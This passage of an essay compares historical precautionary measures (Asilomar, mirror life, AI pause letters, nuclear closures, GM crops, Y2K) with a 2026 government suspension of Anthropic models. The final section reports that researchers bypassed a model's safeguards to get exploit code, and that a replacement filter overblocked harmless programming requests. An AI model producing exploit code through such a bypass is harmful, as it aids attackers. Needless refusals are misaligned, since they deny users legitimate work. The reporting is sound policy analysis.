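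She also doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field on a strong suspicion of danger, because they wanted to continue their experiments and avoid government regulation. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for relaxing rules when a danger fades, but a much weaker one for giving up something valuable that still looks dangerous.

Historians and biologists reassessed the 1975 meeting at a fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2025 called The Spirit of Asilomar. One of the organisers says in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking that came out of the meeting largely equated physical containment with safety. Containment doesn't help with organisms that people intend to release, such as modified crops. It doesn't help with most AI models either, because a company can't physically contain a model that it sells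 to the public.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror life", which nobody has built. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one of them. For example, proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the mirror-image molecules, and in principle somebody could assemble a whole bacterium from them.

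Such a bacterium could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The enzymes that normally break bacteria down would not fit it, nor would most of the viruses that kill bacteria in soil and water. It might infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. It could feed on some common nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

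Adamala and her co-authors thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make the bacteria, and that funders not support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Several of the group, including Adamala, had been interested in making mirror cells and gave up the goal, much as Berg had stopped his own experiment.

Scientists discussed the warning at the 2025 anniversary meeting and at conferences in Paris and Manchester that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Much of the debate since then has been about which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down, and chemists who work on them don't want a ban on mirror bacteria to stop that research. A mirror-image version of the ribosome,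 the machine that cells use to make proteins, is a harder case because it would help produce such drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

### Calls to halt AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* compares such calls with the biologists' moratorium, which lasted about as long as the proposed pause. But no leading company paused because of the letter. Elon Musk signed it and founded his own AI company the same year.

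| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg committee's letter, 1974 | Three types of genetic experiment | Molecular biologists | Everyone stopped until the conference |
| Warning about mirror life, 2024 | Attempts to build mirror bacteria | A few laboratories and their funders | Some scientists gave up the goal |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Competing companies | No leading company paused |
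| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Companies and governments everywhere | Companies continued |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits | Developers under American law | Congress has not passed it |

The same institute organised the 2025 statement. Its signatories wanted to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would enact such a ban and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

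The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases in which scientists or companies restrained themselves in circumstances somewhat like AI's. Self-restraint seemed more likely when the risks were salient, the field was small and the government looked ready to intervene. Support from respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals also helped.

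The biologists who observed the 1974 moratorium on some genetic-engineering experiments mostly knew each other, and many relied on the same public funder. They competed for credit for discoveries, but a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the experiment to get any. An AI company can earn money from a model without telling anyone how it trained it. If it pauses alone, it may lose its customers and then the investors it needs to pay for the next model. Genentech, the first big genetic-engineering company, was founded in 1976, so commercial biotechnology grew up in a field that already had rules.

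Some respected AI scientists are worried about the technology's risks, which is clearer now than in 2015, when Grace wrote that researchers in the field rarely led efforts to reduce them. But these scientists do not control the money, and no funder has power over OpenAI or Google comparable to the NIH's power over a university laboratory.

It was also easier to say what the biologists should stop doing. A scientist knows before starting an experiment whether it will put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria, but an AI developer often can't tell what a model will be able to do until after training it. *Reason* magazine objected in November 2026 that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A narrower definition might avoid that but fail to cover the dangerous system, and nobody has yet found a description of superintelligence as clear as the three items on Berg's list.

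The move from open letters to legislation makes sense given this history. A law would bind a cautious company's competitors as well as the company itself, at least within one country. It would also be harder to change than the NIH guidelines were.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of caution that went too far. The research site Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people, nearly all through air pollution, for every terawatt-hour of electricity it generates. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. The estimate for nuclear power is about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

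The death rate for nuclear power depends on how many deaths are attributed to Chernobyl, because nobody can identify most of the cancers that radiation causes. Our World in Data counts 433. The World Health Organization and others estimate that the eventual total could be up to about 9,000, and a report for Green members of the European Parliament put it as high as 60,000. The world's reactors had produced about 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021. With 9,000 deaths from Chernobyl, nuclear power would have killed about 0.12 people per terawatt-hour, and with 60,000 about 0.64. Even at the higher rate, coal would be nearly forty times as deadly. The figure for coal comes from older European power stations, and modern filters reduce it. But even if filters prevented nine deaths in ten, coal would kill about four times as many people per terawatt-hour as nuclear power, using the highest estimate for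 Chernobyl.

Safety rules probably made reactors more expensive, though people disagree about how much. After adjusting for inflation, American plants finished in the 1980s cost several times as much to build as those begun in the late 1960s. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate.

The nuclear industry was in trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, though supporters of nuclear power often blame the reaction to the accident. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that by late 1975 utilities had put off 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine more. They ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978. Inflation had raised the cost of borrowing, and demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than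 forecasters had expected. After the accident, regulators demanded changes to plants that were already half built, and the delays were very expensive because utilities were paying high interest on their loans.

This rules out Three Mile Island as the original cause, but regulation could still have been one, since it had been getting stricter since the early 1970s. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, because inspections and design changes keep workers waiting. South Korea built standard designs repeatedly and reported falling costs, which suggests that poor management and constant redesign also raised costs in America.

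Germany is a clearer test of caution because its government closed reactors that were already running. It shut eight after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of their study, they estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the published version, they estimated the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths.

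German coal use nevertheless fell over the decade as wind and solar power grew. The economists argue that it would have fallen faster without the closures. The yearly harm from the closures should shrink as Germany burns less coal. Closing the reactors also reduced the risk of an accident, but the economists calculated that the policy would look worthwhile only to a government that greatly overestimated that risk.

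The evidence about coal was available in 2011 and did not change the decision. People can picture a reactor accident, but nobody can name the individuals a particular coal plant has killed. During the gas shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government kept the last reactors open for an extra three and a half months. By then it could not easily bring back the others, because their owners had begun to dismantle them. By contrast, a government that forbids an AI company to release a model can reverse the ban a month later if the company still has the weights.

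### Genetically modified crops

Europeans have been wary of genetically modified crops for nearly thirty years. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998 and started again in 2004, but its farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half of them have done so. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food.

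Europe did adjust in places. It imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, and in December 2025 negotiators provisionally agreed to treat many gene-edited plants like conventional ones. Europeans also accepted insulin from genetically modified bacteria in the 1980s with little fuss. Patients with diabetes could see the benefit, but shoppers gained nothing obvious from maize that was easier to grow. The restriction therefore had few determined opponents in Europe, even when no evidence of harm appeared.

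### How many alarms were false

Critics of precaution often say that most past alarms were false. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested this claim on 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published an expanded account by Hansen and Tickner. Only four of the 88 cases met the standard for a false alarm, which required that a government had acted and that scientists were later at least 67 per cent confident that the suspected risk was absent.

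| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The study shows that most of the critics' best examples of overreaction failed a strict test. The result is often misread as a false-alarm rate of 4 in 88, or about 5 per cent. But the 88 cases came from books and articles by people looking for overreactions, so they are not a fair sample of all warnings.

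The test also excludes some warnings that were plainly wrong. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the test doesn't count that scare because no government restricted the vaccine. The scare still led parents to leave their children unprotected. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, and the disputed and mixed cases are left out, 15 of the remaining 43 would be false alarms, or about a third. That is too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. The true share among these settled cases is between an eighth and a third.

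Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised the more basic objection that Hansen and his colleagues had called some risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their finding that false alarms are rare is therefore less secure than their finding that critics exaggerate how many there are.

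The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign was a reasonable precaution that went wrong. In January of that year a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918–1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease spread. The head of the federal disease centre and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it, because distributing the vaccine might take too long once people were falling ill.

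Forty million Americans had received the swine flu vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December 1976 over reports of a rare nerve disease among those vaccinated. The flu never came back. Stockpiling the vaccine would have avoided the injuries and still let officials vaccinate people later, but if an epidemic had arrived quickly, people would have blamed President Ford for waiting.

Governments eventually dropped their mistaken precautions in the other cases too, though at different speeds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm. The World Health Organization judged food irradiation safe at ordinary doses in 1981, and the FDA began to allow irradiated spices in 1983, but shoppers remained reluctant to buy irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner think the mistaken precaution did little damage because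 food companies could kill germs in other ways.

### The year-2000 bug

People sometimes disagree, even afterwards, about whether an alarm was false. Many computer programs in the 1990s stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900. Engineers feared failures in banks, power grids and hospitals at midnight on 31 December 1999. The consultancy Gartner estimated that fixing the problem would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Only minor problems occurred, and many people concluded that consultants had invented the danger.

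The best evidence that the millennium bug was exaggerated is that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less than the United States and Britain and had few problems. But those countries depended less on computers, and they could use software that American companies had already repaired. Engineers who set computers' clocks forward before 2000 had also seen programs fail. Some faults were missed, including one that made a Sheffield hospital's computer miscalculate pregnant women's ages and give more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

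The fault was therefore real, and repairs prevented at least some failures. It is much less certain how bad things would have been without them, because every large country that relied heavily on computers made repairs. Some of the money was probably wasted on machines that would have worked anyway.

If AI companies strengthen their safeguards and no catastrophe follows, the same argument is likely to start. Engineers in 1999 could set the clock forward on a spare computer and watch it fail. AI developers could do something similar by publishing their models' test results from before they fixed a fault, although these results won't show how a much more capable system would behave.

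### Two AI models withdrawn in June 2026

The American government's first forced withdrawal of AI models lasted less than three weeks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. On 12 June the company received an order under export-control law to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying, because it could not check users' nationality as they logged in. Lawfare called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

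The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a competent outsider could check it by repeating the test.

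Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users would bypass the safeguards. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter, which Tech Policy Press quoted, that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

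Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also raised more false alarms, blocking harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to CyberScoop, it would probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computers. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) also saw harm in the suspension, saying that foreign customers would hesitate to rely on American AI if Washington could switch it off.

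The government adjusted the restriction quickly. It applied to one company, which knew what the complaint was and had the money and staff to answer it. Nobody had dismantled anything, so restoring access took a day. Whether evidence drove the decision is much less clear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had used no formal tests and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. It added that officials' existing quarrel with Anthropic made their motives hard to judge. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) presents the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that there is no coherent legal standard for using this power. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the government repeatedly changing its mind.

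Anthropic has proposed scoring how serious a bypass is by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. This resembles Asilomar's practice of matching precautions to risk, and it has the same weakness, since the people who would have to follow the rules are also writing them. The company says it eventually wants the rules written into law, and it has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models.

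By the autumn the government had a framework for reviewing new AI models, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not released the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. The NIH, by contrast, had published its guidelines in 1976, so biologists could see which rule applied to an experiment and argue that it was too strict.
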